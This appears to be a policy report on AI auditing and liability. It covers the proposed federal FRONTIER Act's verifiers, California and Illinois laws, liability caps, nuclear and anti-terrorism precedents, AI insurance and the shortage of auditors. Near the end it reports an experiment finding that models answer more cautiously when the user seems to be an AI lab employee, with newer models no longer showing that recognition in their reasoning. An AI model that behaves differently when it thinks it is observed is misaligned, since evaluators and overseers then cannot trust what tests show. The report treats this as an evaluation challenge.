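| By March 15 (14 days) | Halden tells Tern in writing what it has done or plans to do |
| By March 22 (7 days later) | Tern gives Halden a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| By March 31 (30 days after the report) | Halden sends the Commerce Department a summary of the findings and Tern's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of Tern's report |
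| By September 1 | Tern sends its next report |

Sending the report to Halden and the Commerce Department at the same time makes it harder for Halden to get a finding softened before officials see it. The department would also get Tern's full report, whereas Illinois officials will routinely receive only redacted audits. But the bill would not stop Tern from discussing a draft with Halden in February, so the regulations should require Tern to keep its drafts and record any changes Halden asked for.

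Suppose Halden repeats the test but leaves the software connected because customers pay for it. On March 22, Tern writes that this is inadequate. Halden includes the opinion in its March 31 filing and has now met all its deadlines. The bill has no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's advice. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill's listed penalties are for acts such as refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting facts.

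The public might not learn about the disagreement either. Halden would have to publish Tern's original report, with redactions, but not the later opinion that its response was inadequate. Freedom of information requests would not help, because the bill exempts the reports and supporting materials that the Commerce Department receives. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a more open approach that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, in which an evaluator would publish its review of the developer's risk report, including whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Congress could get much of the same benefit by requiring Halden to publish the March 22 opinion.

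Tern would have to act before September if it learned something important. If it decided on May 4 that a new jailbreak had made its earlier conclusions wrong, it would have until May 11 to send a supplemental report. Halden would have seven days to respond, and Tern would have another seven to give its opinion. Both documents would be due at the Commerce Department by June 1.

If Tern concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day. Halden could demand a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model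 because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite a different reason, such as export control, as they did in June when they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

### Where the incentives favor leniency

Halden chooses Tern, pays it and can replace it. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer change IVOs after a critical report without explaining why. It bans paying compliance auditors according to their results but has no such ban for IVOs, leaving IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. If Tern has two clients, upsetting one puts half its income at risk. Experiments with pollution auditors suggest that this kind of pressure affects what auditors report.

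The threat of losing its license would discourage Tern from doing poor assessments, but only if the government was likely enough to notice them. Suppose Tern could save $5 million a year by skipping its hardest tests, and expects its license to bring in $30 million in future profit. If the Commerce Department has a 10% chance of catching it each year, Tern's expected loss is $3 million, so it still comes out ahead by skipping the tests. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $6 million, which is more than Tern saves.

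The bill gives the government a good way to raise that chance. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, and could assign it to a rival IVO. The rival would have a commercial reason to find what Tern had missed, since Tern's clients would need a new IVO if Tern lost its license. But with only two or three IVOs in the market, each might be lenient with the others because it expected them to check its own work later. The Commerce Department would need some testers of its own to prevent this.

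It would help if the Under Secretary chose some of these retests at random, and if each IVO had a fixed term during which the developer could not dismiss it without government approval. An IVO would then worry less about displeasing its client and more about making a bad assessment. The bill seems to let the Under Secretary adopt random retests without further legislation, but it would be safer to write the fixed term into the law.

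### Who would become an IVO?

Fathom, an advocacy group that also sponsored California's law, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Several parts of the bill would help new firms enter that market. An IVO could hire subcontractors, so a small biology laboratory could sell its expertise without getting a license or learning to assess a company's management. The bill also wouldn't require developers to hire an IVO until at least one was available, whereas Illinois developers need an auditor from January 2028 whether or not enough good ones exist.

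Very large developers would have one year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August 2027. If the Under Secretary then issued the first such license on March 1, 2028, developers would have until March 1, 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that September. By then, two and a half years after the bill became law, a developer could have replaced its best model several times.

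This start date avoids one of the problems with the Pentagon's cybersecurity program, which fixed its dates years ahead without a plan for a shortage of assessors. But the bill has no deadline for issuing the first license, so an Under Secretary who disliked the law could delay it indefinitely by finding every plan inadequate. Investors would also have little idea when paying clients would appear. And licensing a single IVO, even one with room for only one client, would set the start date for every very large developer. If five of them needed an IVO and the only licensed one could serve two, the other three would break the law through no fault of their own, unless the government agreed to wait. Congress could fix this by setting a date for the first license and starting the requirement only when licensed IVOs had room for every developer it covered.

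GAO would have to report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand, what was keeping new ones out and how independent they were. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before anyone had a license. It could still be useful, because Congress would learn from an empty market that the Under Secretary was moving slowly or the requirements were too strict.

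The independence requirement could keep good firms out if the Under Secretary read it too strictly. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or been paid by one. A rule that excluded everyone with past ties to the industry might leave mostly general consultancies, which lack those ties because they have never tested frontier models. A better rule would bar an IVO's staff from holding shares in AI companies and make them wait a few years before assessing a former employer.

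### Protecting IVOs from lawsuits

An IVO that might have to pay for a catastrophe could find it hard to stay in business or buy insurance. The FRONTIER Act therefore protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case, and could not demand documents until a judge had considered a motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not be liable for willful misconduct.

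The case for immunity is fairly strong. An IVO with $20 million in assets could not pay for $10 billion in damage, so suing it would get victims very little. The threat of lawsuits would also put the IVO's entire business at risk whenever it took on a client, which might keep away careful firms with a lot to lose. The bill does not give the developer the same protection, so victims could still sue the company that built the model, which can better afford to pay.

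But this version of the protection is too broad. If an IVO deliberately ignored a weakness and the model then caused a $2 billion blackout without injuring anyone, the power company could not sue the IVO. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, although general laws against lying to federal agencies would presumably still apply. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, which might be the only way for people outside the government to learn how an assessment went wrong. Congress could keep the protection for honest mistakes but allow lawsuits over deliberate falsification of any kind, with damages limited to a few times the IVO's fees.

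The immunity could also disadvantage small specialists. A subcontractor takes on all of an IVO's duties for its part of the work, but the bill gives immunity only to licensed IVOs. The twelve biologists might therefore be the only people working on the assessment whom a victim could sue for an ordinary mistake. This looks like a drafting error, and Congress could easily correct it.

### What would happen to state laws?

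The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, or incident reporting. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement. States could still set conditions for their own purchases and pass laws that apply to businesses in general, protect children, or regulate the people and companies that use AI.

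Developers would no longer have to prepare similar reports for several states, but there could be a period with fewer rules than there are now. The bill does not delay the ban on state laws, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. IVO assessments would start later still. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes an earlier House proposal whose ban would have expired. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date, so states could not step in if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO. Keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement started would solve both problems.

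The bill is unlikely to pass this year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will by then hold the majority, and Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026) reports that the tech industry group Chamber of Progress hopes this will bring more attention to consumer protection.

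### How California's bill lost its commission

California's SB 813 changed a great deal on its way to becoming law. Under the original bill of February 2025, the state attorney general would have appointed private organizations for three-year terms to write safety standards and certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* says certification might have given a developer some protection in court.

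By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). In the June version, its seven members included the attorney general, the head of the state accountancy board, and representatives of AI businesses, academia, civil society and workers. The commission would have written a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced standard for systems that did substantially better. IVOs would have judged systems against the advanced standard, including whether their risks were appropriate for their intended purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that AI safety groups supported this version and tech trade associations opposed it.

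The bill Governor Newsom signed on September 9 left out the commission and its two standards. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when they can lose the title. The agency must consider their technical expertise and independence. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. After its first year, an IVO must report annually on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

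Without the commission, California will judge whether an auditor is competent but will not publish its own standard for how safe an AI system should be. So two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same system without either breaking a state rule. Their annual reports will at least let customers compare their methods.

No company has to hire a licensed auditor, and the law gives those that do only a small advantage in court. An audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Suppose a company expects a $5 million lawsuit and an audit costs $200,000. If the company thinks the audit would cut its chance of losing from 20% to 14%, the audit would save it $300,000 on average and be worth buying. If the audit would only cut the chance to 18%, it would save $100,000 on average and not be worth buying.

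Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry could help legislators count the auditors and make bad ones easier to identify. An earlier version of the bill would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state estimate that running that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the state divided that cost equally among 50 auditors, each would owe at least $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford much more easily than a small testing laboratory.

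California has therefore started to organize an AI auditing profession, but as of July 2026 it had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Virginia has gone less far with HB 797, which provides for a study. The study could help the state write a better law, but it does not give anyone a reason to hire an auditor.

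Illinois did the opposite by requiring audits without licensing the auditors, and the two states' laws could complement each other. California's designation rules are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, so they will probably come too late for the first Illinois audits. In later years, a developer could reassure readers of its audit by choosing an auditor California had vetted. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its current form, California could probably keep designating IVOs, because its law puts no obligation on developers, but developers covered by the Illinois law would no longer have to hire auditors.

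## Does a liability cap raise or lower spending on safety?

California's new law gives an audited company only a slight advantage in court. A legislature could offer a much bigger advantage by capping the company's damages. On its own, a liability cap gives companies less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to prevent one. But if only companies with a safety certificate get the cap, some may spend more on safety to qualify.

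### A $10 billion accident

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion in damage. Safeguards costing $40 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. Assume for now that the developer must pay for the damage from any accident it causes, however careful it was, and that it has enough money to do so.

Without safeguards, the developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, which is 1% of $10 billion. With them, it expects to pay $20 million. The safeguards save $80 million and cost $40 million, so the developer buys them.

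Now suppose the legislature caps every developer's liability at $1 billion. The damages a developer can expect to pay fall to $10 million a year without safeguards and $2 million with them. The safeguards now save the developer only $8 million a year, which is less than they cost, so it stops buying them, and the accident becomes five times as likely.

The legislature could instead offer the cap only to developers that are certified as having the safeguards. A certified developer would expect to pay $40 million a year for safeguards and $2 million in damages, for a total of $42 million. An uncertified developer would be liable for the full $10 billion, but a court cannot collect more than the developer owns. The table shows what developers of different sizes would expect to pay each year, in millions of dollars.

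| Developer's assets | No safeguards | Safeguards, no cap | Safeguards and cap | What the offer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 30 | 46 | 42 | Nothing, because going without safeguards is still cheapest |
| $4.5 billion | 45 | 49 | 42 | The developer buys the safeguards |
| $8 billion | 80 | 56 | 42 | The developer saves money on safeguards it would have bought anyway |
| $10 billion or more | 100 | 60 | 42 | The same, with a larger saving |

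A developer with assets below $4.2 billion would decline the offer, because 1% of its assets is less than $42 million. The offer changes behavior only for developers with assets between $4.2 billion and $5 billion, since those with more would have bought the safeguards anyway. A lower cap would hardly widen this range. Even complete immunity for certified developers would only lower its bottom end from $4.2 billion to $4 billion.

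### Who pays for the rest of the damage?

If a certified developer causes the accident, it pays $1 billion. The other $9 billion falls on the victims, their insurers, or taxpayers if the government steps in. For a developer with $10 billion, the cap shifts $18 million a year in expected losses (0.2% of $9 billion) onto other people without making anyone safer.

With the $4.5 billion developer, by contrast, the offer leaves other people $37 million a year better off. Without the offer, the developer skips the safeguards, and other people expect to bear $55 million a year because the developer could pay for less than half of the damage. With the offer, they expect to bear $18 million.

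Whether the public gains depends on how many developers of each size there are. With one $4.5 billion developer and three $10 billion ones, the public would gain $37 million from the first and lose $54 million from the others. Society as a whole would still gain, because an accident would be less likely, but the developers would collect more than all of that gain. A certification fee that rose with a developer's assets could move some of that money into a fund for victims. A flat fee would work badly, because anything over $3 million would deter the $4.5 billion developer.

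The leading AI companies are worth far more than $5 billion, so for an accident of this size the cap would mostly give them a discount on precautions they already had reason to take. It could change their behavior only for a much larger disaster. If every figure in the example were 100 times as large, the cap would change the behavior of developers worth between $420 billion and $500 billion.

### The judgment-proof problem

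The $3 billion developer is judgment-proof because it could not pay for a $10 billion accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this reduces the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 has no more to lose from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one, so they will take only as much care as they would to avoid the smaller one.

In Shavell's model, the ideal spending on care, x, minimizes x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that spending and L is the loss. A company with assets smaller than L counts only part of the loss, so it spends too little, or nothing if it has very few assets. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

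The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts reliably accepted the $40 million safeguards as reasonable, a developer that bought them would owe nothing after an accident. Every developer with more than $4 billion would then buy them, a slightly better result than under the certified cap. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that AI developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care. So a certificate is most useful when developers cannot tell what a court would consider reasonable.

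Mandatory insurance is another remedy. A company with few assets has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. If the law required $10 billion of cover, and an insurer charged $100 million without safeguards and $20 million with them, even the $3 billion developer would buy the safeguards. This works only if the insurer can observe the safeguards. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer that cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators will charge the same premium either way, so the utility will have less reason to train them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of a business, including some that should be in it.

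### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that victims can prove who harmed them. Van der Merwe's article describes a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and would struggle to connect the theft to anything the developer did.

This can strengthen the argument for a certified cap. If victims could prove their case only 45% of the time, the safeguards would save even a $10 billion developer just $36 million a year, too little for it to buy them under ordinary liability. It would buy them to get the cap, because it would expect to pay $40.9 million if certified and $45 million if not. If victims succeeded only 30% of the time, the developer would not buy the safeguards even to get the cap, and only a direct requirement would get them built.

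Legal uncertainty also makes protection in court more valuable to a developer, because even a careful one might lose a negligence case if a jury misunderstood the technology. A developer facing unpredictable lawsuits might keep a useful product off the market.

The quality of the certificate matters even more. Suppose a developer could get one with $10 million of paperwork that did nothing to prevent accidents. It would expect to pay $20 million a year in total, so every developer with more than $2 billion would get the certificate. Those with more than $5 billion would otherwise have bought safeguards, and would now drop them. A cap that depends on a weak certificate can therefore make the largest developers less safe.

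A good inspection could improve safety without any cap. For example, an inspector might show the $3 billion developer that its accident risk is 3%, not 1%, and that the same safeguards would cut it to 0.6%. The developer's expected annual loss without safeguards would then rise from $30 million to $90 million. With safeguards, the total would be $58 million, including their cost, so the developer would buy them even without legal protection.

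### Liability, testing and approval in one model

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) uses an economic model to compare liability with other rules. In the model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer can test it on a small group before deciding whether to sell it to everyone.

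A simplified version shows why the developer is not careful enough. In a society of 100 people, including the developer, a customer will pay $100 to use the algorithm, but that use has a 3% chance of costing each of the 100 people $100. The expected harm is $300, so the sale is bad for society, but the developer makes it because they bear only $3 of that harm.

Full liability solves this problem because the developer would expect to owe the other 99 people $297, but limited liability does not. In a 2024 version of the model, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that a developer could not owe more than its sales revenue. Under that cap, the developer in this example would owe at most $100 for the sale, or $3 on average, so it would still sell.

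Requiring a regulator's approval does not by itself stop developers from building algorithms that are too risky. The regulator might announce that it will reject any algorithm more novel than the ideal. But once a developer has paid to build one, its benefits may still outweigh its harms, and rejecting it would make society worse off. Developers expect the regulator to approve it anyway, so the announcement does not deter them. The 2023 paper therefore recommended combining mandatory testing with liability, which came close to the ideal when testing was cheap, even if liability was limited.

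The recommendation has since changed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) focuses on developers who are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A developer who thinks the chance of harm in the example is 0.1% would expect to owe only $9.90 under full liability, and would make the sale. The regulator cannot correct for this with a tax because it cannot observe the beliefs of the developer, who could claim to be worried to get a lower rate.

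Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend that the regulator decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited release first. The regulator would then use the results of any limited release to approve or withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this produces the ideal outcome even with limited liability. Approval works better than in earlier versions partly because the 2026 model takes the algorithm as given, so the developer no longer chooses how risky an algorithm to build. The result also depends on the regulator acting in the public interest and learning enough from the test, which would be hard for an agency short of testers.

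### Nuclear power's liability cap

Congress has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage companies to build reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, about $16.3 billion is available for each accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims.

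Victims get two benefits in return for the cap. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defenses, and money to pay claims is already set aside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million. An AI safe harbor that only made lawsuits harder would give victims neither benefit.

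No American nuclear accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so nobody has tested the cap. The Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

An individual operator has much less at stake than $16.3 billion. Suppose a better backup pump would reduce a plant's yearly chance of a $16.3 billion accident by one in a thousand. The pump would prevent $16.3 million a year in expected damage, but save the plant's owner only about $166,000 in shared payments, because those payments are split equally among 95 reactors. The owner also has reasons to invest in safety apart from liability, since an accident could destroy its reactor and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant that breaks its rules. The economist Anthony Heyes notes that the United States has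 managed accident risk mainly through regulation, while Price-Anderson took much of the liability for damage outside the plant away from individual operators. The industry's safety record is therefore weak evidence of whether a cap makes companies spend more on safety.

### What is the nuclear cap worth?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators would otherwise need more insurance. Estimates of its value vary widely. Grist reports that the federal Energy Information Administration put it at about $30 million per reactor per year, in 1991 dollars. The economists Dubin and Rothwell estimated $22 million in 1990, but a later paper by Heyes and a co-author reduced this to a tenth, according to Daily Kos. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant, or about $600,000 a year per reactor.

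Some of the difference comes from changes in the law and in prices, but most of it comes from how likely the forecasters thought a huge accident was and how much damage they thought it would do. How far the cap weakens safety incentives depends on the same two factors. If the expected loss above the cap is $600,000 a year, an operator that had to bear it would have little reason to change anything. If the expected loss is $30 million a year, the operator might rebuild part of the plant. Estimates for AI would probably differ even more, because nobody has decades of operating records.

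### Inspectors from insurers and rival plants

Nuclear insurers employ engineers to examine the plants they cover. The insurance broker WTW (2026) interviewed an engineer from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes the liability policies, about how the pool assesses new reactor designs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the plants themselves, has staff and contract engineers who work to prevent losses, according to Business Wire.

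These inspectors have power mainly because a reactor's owner needs insurance to keep its license. An insurer that threatens to withdraw cover can therefore demand repairs costing far more than the premium. The price of liability insurance gives the inspectors little power. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even a free policy would not pay for many safety improvements.

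Plant operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to every American plant. Membership is nominally voluntary, but Devanney, a commentator and fierce critic of the NRC, argues that an operator would find it almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Devanney traces INPO's creation to the shared payments under Price-Anderson, which made every operator an insurer of the others.

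Those payments give operators a good reason to inspect each other. In the backup pump example, the 95 shares add up to almost the entire saving, so the operators as a group would want the plant to buy the pump even if its owner did not. But the shared payments cannot fully explain why INPO began when it did. In 1979 each owner risked only $5 million per reactor, and probably worried more that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant.

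American reactors have become much more reliable since then. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% in most years since 2000. INPO probably contributed to this, though the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running.

### A cap for anti-terrorism technology

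The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to the certified cap in the example. After the September 11 attacks, companies that made bomb detectors or provided security guards feared that a single failure could bankrupt them. The Act lets the Department of Homeland Security approve such products and services. An approved seller must carry as much liability insurance as the department requires, and does not have to pay more than that amount if the product or service fails during a terrorist attack.

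A seller can apply for a higher level of approval by showing that its product works as intended, meets its specifications and is safe to use. If approved, it can claim a defense in court that usually defeats the case unless the seller misled the department. The act therefore gives security companies a reason to test their products and document the results, and it creates some paid work for specialists in preparing and reviewing applications.

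The protection applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security declares that an event was an act of terrorism. No secretary did so in the law's first two decades, so courts have had little chance to decide how strong the protection is. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the venue's owner, MGM Resorts, argued that the law protected it because it had hired an approved security company. MGM later settled with the victims for up to $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument.

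Copying the act for AI would have a drawback, since a liability cap encourages companies to sell more of a product as well as to get it certified. Congress could accept some loss of liability for bomb detectors because wider use should reduce harm from terrorists. But an AI model whose developer is protected by a cap might help an attacker. The comparison works better for defensive products, such as software that finds security flaws before criminals do.

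### Trading certificates for protection in AI

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers could choose to meet the standards of a government-licensed private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If the government revoked the body's license for negligence, the developers it had certified would lose that protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

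Ball's plan would protect the developer in only one of three possible disasters that van der Merwe and colleagues describe. It would apply if a criminal used a model without proper safeguards to write a computer worm, but not if researchers testing a model let a worm escape, or if a user asked a model to make money and it hacked into bank accounts.

It makes sense to consider protecting developers from liability for misuse because the law on it is especially unclear. If a criminal used an AI model to create a computer worm, a court might decide that the developer should have foreseen it, or that the criminal alone was responsible. State courts have disagreed similarly over gun makers' liability for shootings. Making the protection depend on a certificate would clarify what developers had to do and give them a reason to pay someone to check that they had done it.

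But the criminal will rarely have enough money to compensate the victims, and protection would also remove the developer's incentive to go beyond the certificate. Suppose the developer in the earlier example finds a $5 million safeguard that would cut its accident risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard would save the developer $10 million under full liability, so it would be worth buying. Under the $1 billion cap it would save only $1 million, so the developer would wait until the standard required it. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislators to be cautious about such protection for similar reasons. Courts normally treat obeying a regulation as the minimum, and can still find a company careless if it ignored a danger the regulator had missed.

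California considered a similar trade in SB 813. As written in spring 2025, the bill would have helped certified developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. One version would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The law Governor Newsom signed in 2026 has no such presumption.

Other safe-harbor laws and bills ask for less outside checking than Ball does.

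| Law or bill | What the company must do | What protection it gets |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 | Publish documents about how its model works and where it fails | Immunity from many lawsuits over errors when professionals, such as doctors, use the model |
| Utah HB 452, a 2025 law on mental health chatbots | Write, file and follow a safety policy that includes testing | A defense against some claims about unlawful professional conduct |
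| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | Find the violation through its own testing or review while following a recognized AI risk framework | A defense when the state attorney general enforces the act |
| Illinois SB 3444, proposed in 2026 | Publish safety and transparency reports | No liability for the largest disasters unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly |

None of these four measures requires an independent audit. The Texas law rewards companies for looking for their own faults, which could lead them to hire some internal testers. The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, is the most worrying because it covers the largest harms and a developer could qualify for immunity by publishing documents. This condition is similar to the $10 million of paperwork in the earlier example, although a developer that behaved recklessly would still be liable. Illinois instead enacted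 its audit law, SB 315, which gives developers no such immunity.

### Do insurers cover AI risk?

Many general insurers would rather not cover AI liability. Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports from late 2025 that major insurers were trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. According to the Financial Times, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve such exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI liabilities has no reason to inspect a customer's precautions or offer a discount for them.

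Specialist insurers do price some AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by faulty chatbots. To set a premium, these companies have to assess how often a system fails, so they need testers. Their policies suit fairly common, modest losses, such as those from a chatbot promising customers the wrong refund, because insurers can learn from past claims.

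Much less cover is available for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, which is 3% of the damage in the $10 billion accident. A policy that small would also do little to encourage safety. Even if the premium exactly matched the risk, the safeguards in the example would reduce it only from $3 million to $600,000. That $2.4 million saving would not justify spending $40 million on the safeguards.

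Insurers also worry that one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. A car insurer can rely on most customers not crashing on the same day, but an AI insurer might have to pay nearly all its claims together. Mandatory insurance, which Trout argues for, would need to overcome this shortage of cover, perhaps with a shared layer of insurance like the one for nuclear power.

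Five large AI developers would each have to risk about $3 billion to match the layer of liability coverage that 95 reactors now provide. They could afford this more easily than most utilities, and would have a strong reason to inspect one another. But nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by showing other operators how they ran their plants. An AI developer would be letting competitors' engineers study its best model. Developers would accept inspection more easily if it were done by a body with its own permanent staff, as long as those inspectors could not leave for a rival soon afterwards.

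## Are there enough qualified people, and do mandates produce them?

Every audit law, license and certificate described so far depends on people who can do the checking. Thousands of companies that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine may need someone to review how they manage it, and an experienced auditor can learn much of that work. The few companies that train the most capable models need far fewer outside experts, but hardly anyone has the skills to check those models.

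### Four jobs

| Job | Typical task | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | Measure whether a model can help someone design a virus | Machine learning, experimental design and enough biology to judge the answers |
| Security tester | Trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, or break into the servers that hold its weights | Hacking, and the ways language models fail |
| Auditor of governance and controls | Find out whether staff ran the promised tests and whether anyone overruled the results | Evidence, interviewing and law, plus enough about AI to notice a missing test |
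| Internal safety or compliance staff | Run tests, fix faults and keep records | The company's own systems, and what an outsider will ask to see |

Evaluating models is harder than it looks because they can behave differently for different people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab's employee. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator who didn't know this might test a model from a company account and overestimate how careful it is with customers.

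Few people have time to master both auditing and machine learning, since accountants spend years learning to gather evidence and stay independent of a client, while machine learning researchers spend those years building models. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often impractical. "There's no university course for this," said one speaker quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

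*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) describes the same split between firms. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but have not yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Evaluation labs know the models but don't usually audit compliance, and many do research with the developers they would have to examine. The gap is real, though both writers run an AI assurance company and so have a commercial interest in pointing it out.

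An audit team could include both kinds of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks the team should match the developer's role for role, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. For a large developer, that could mean specialists in training data, reinforcement learning, safeguards, security and management. A five-person auditing startup would need subcontractors to cover all of these roles.

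### How many people are there?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and other nontechnical work. Its author listed 70 technical organizations and guessed the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. The count leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, and it may miss staff at large developers. One reader noticed that the figures for past years kept rising as the author learned of more organizations, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. Even at that higher total, most of these people do research and have no auditing experience.

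Bloomberg's Parmy Olson counted safety staff at AI companies in March 2026 and found 373, or 3.4% of the workforce, according to the website Mentat. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the count didn't define "safety", which could mean alignment research, content moderation or policy. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly in product, engineering, research and sales. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

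The British figures look much larger. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the UK's technology department (DSIT), found 524 firms selling AI assurance, with 12,572 employees. But only 84 of those firms specialize in it. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main businesses and 33 companies that built assurance tools for their own use. The employee count includes many people who may never check another company's system. It excludes nonprofits and universities, which do some of the most technical work.

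DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders suggests that these firms are likely to sell more risk assessments and compliance audits than red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Among respondents, 98% had heard of risk assessments and 94% of compliance audits, but only 35% had heard of red teaming. A growing market could therefore employ thousands more people without producing many who can test a frontier model.

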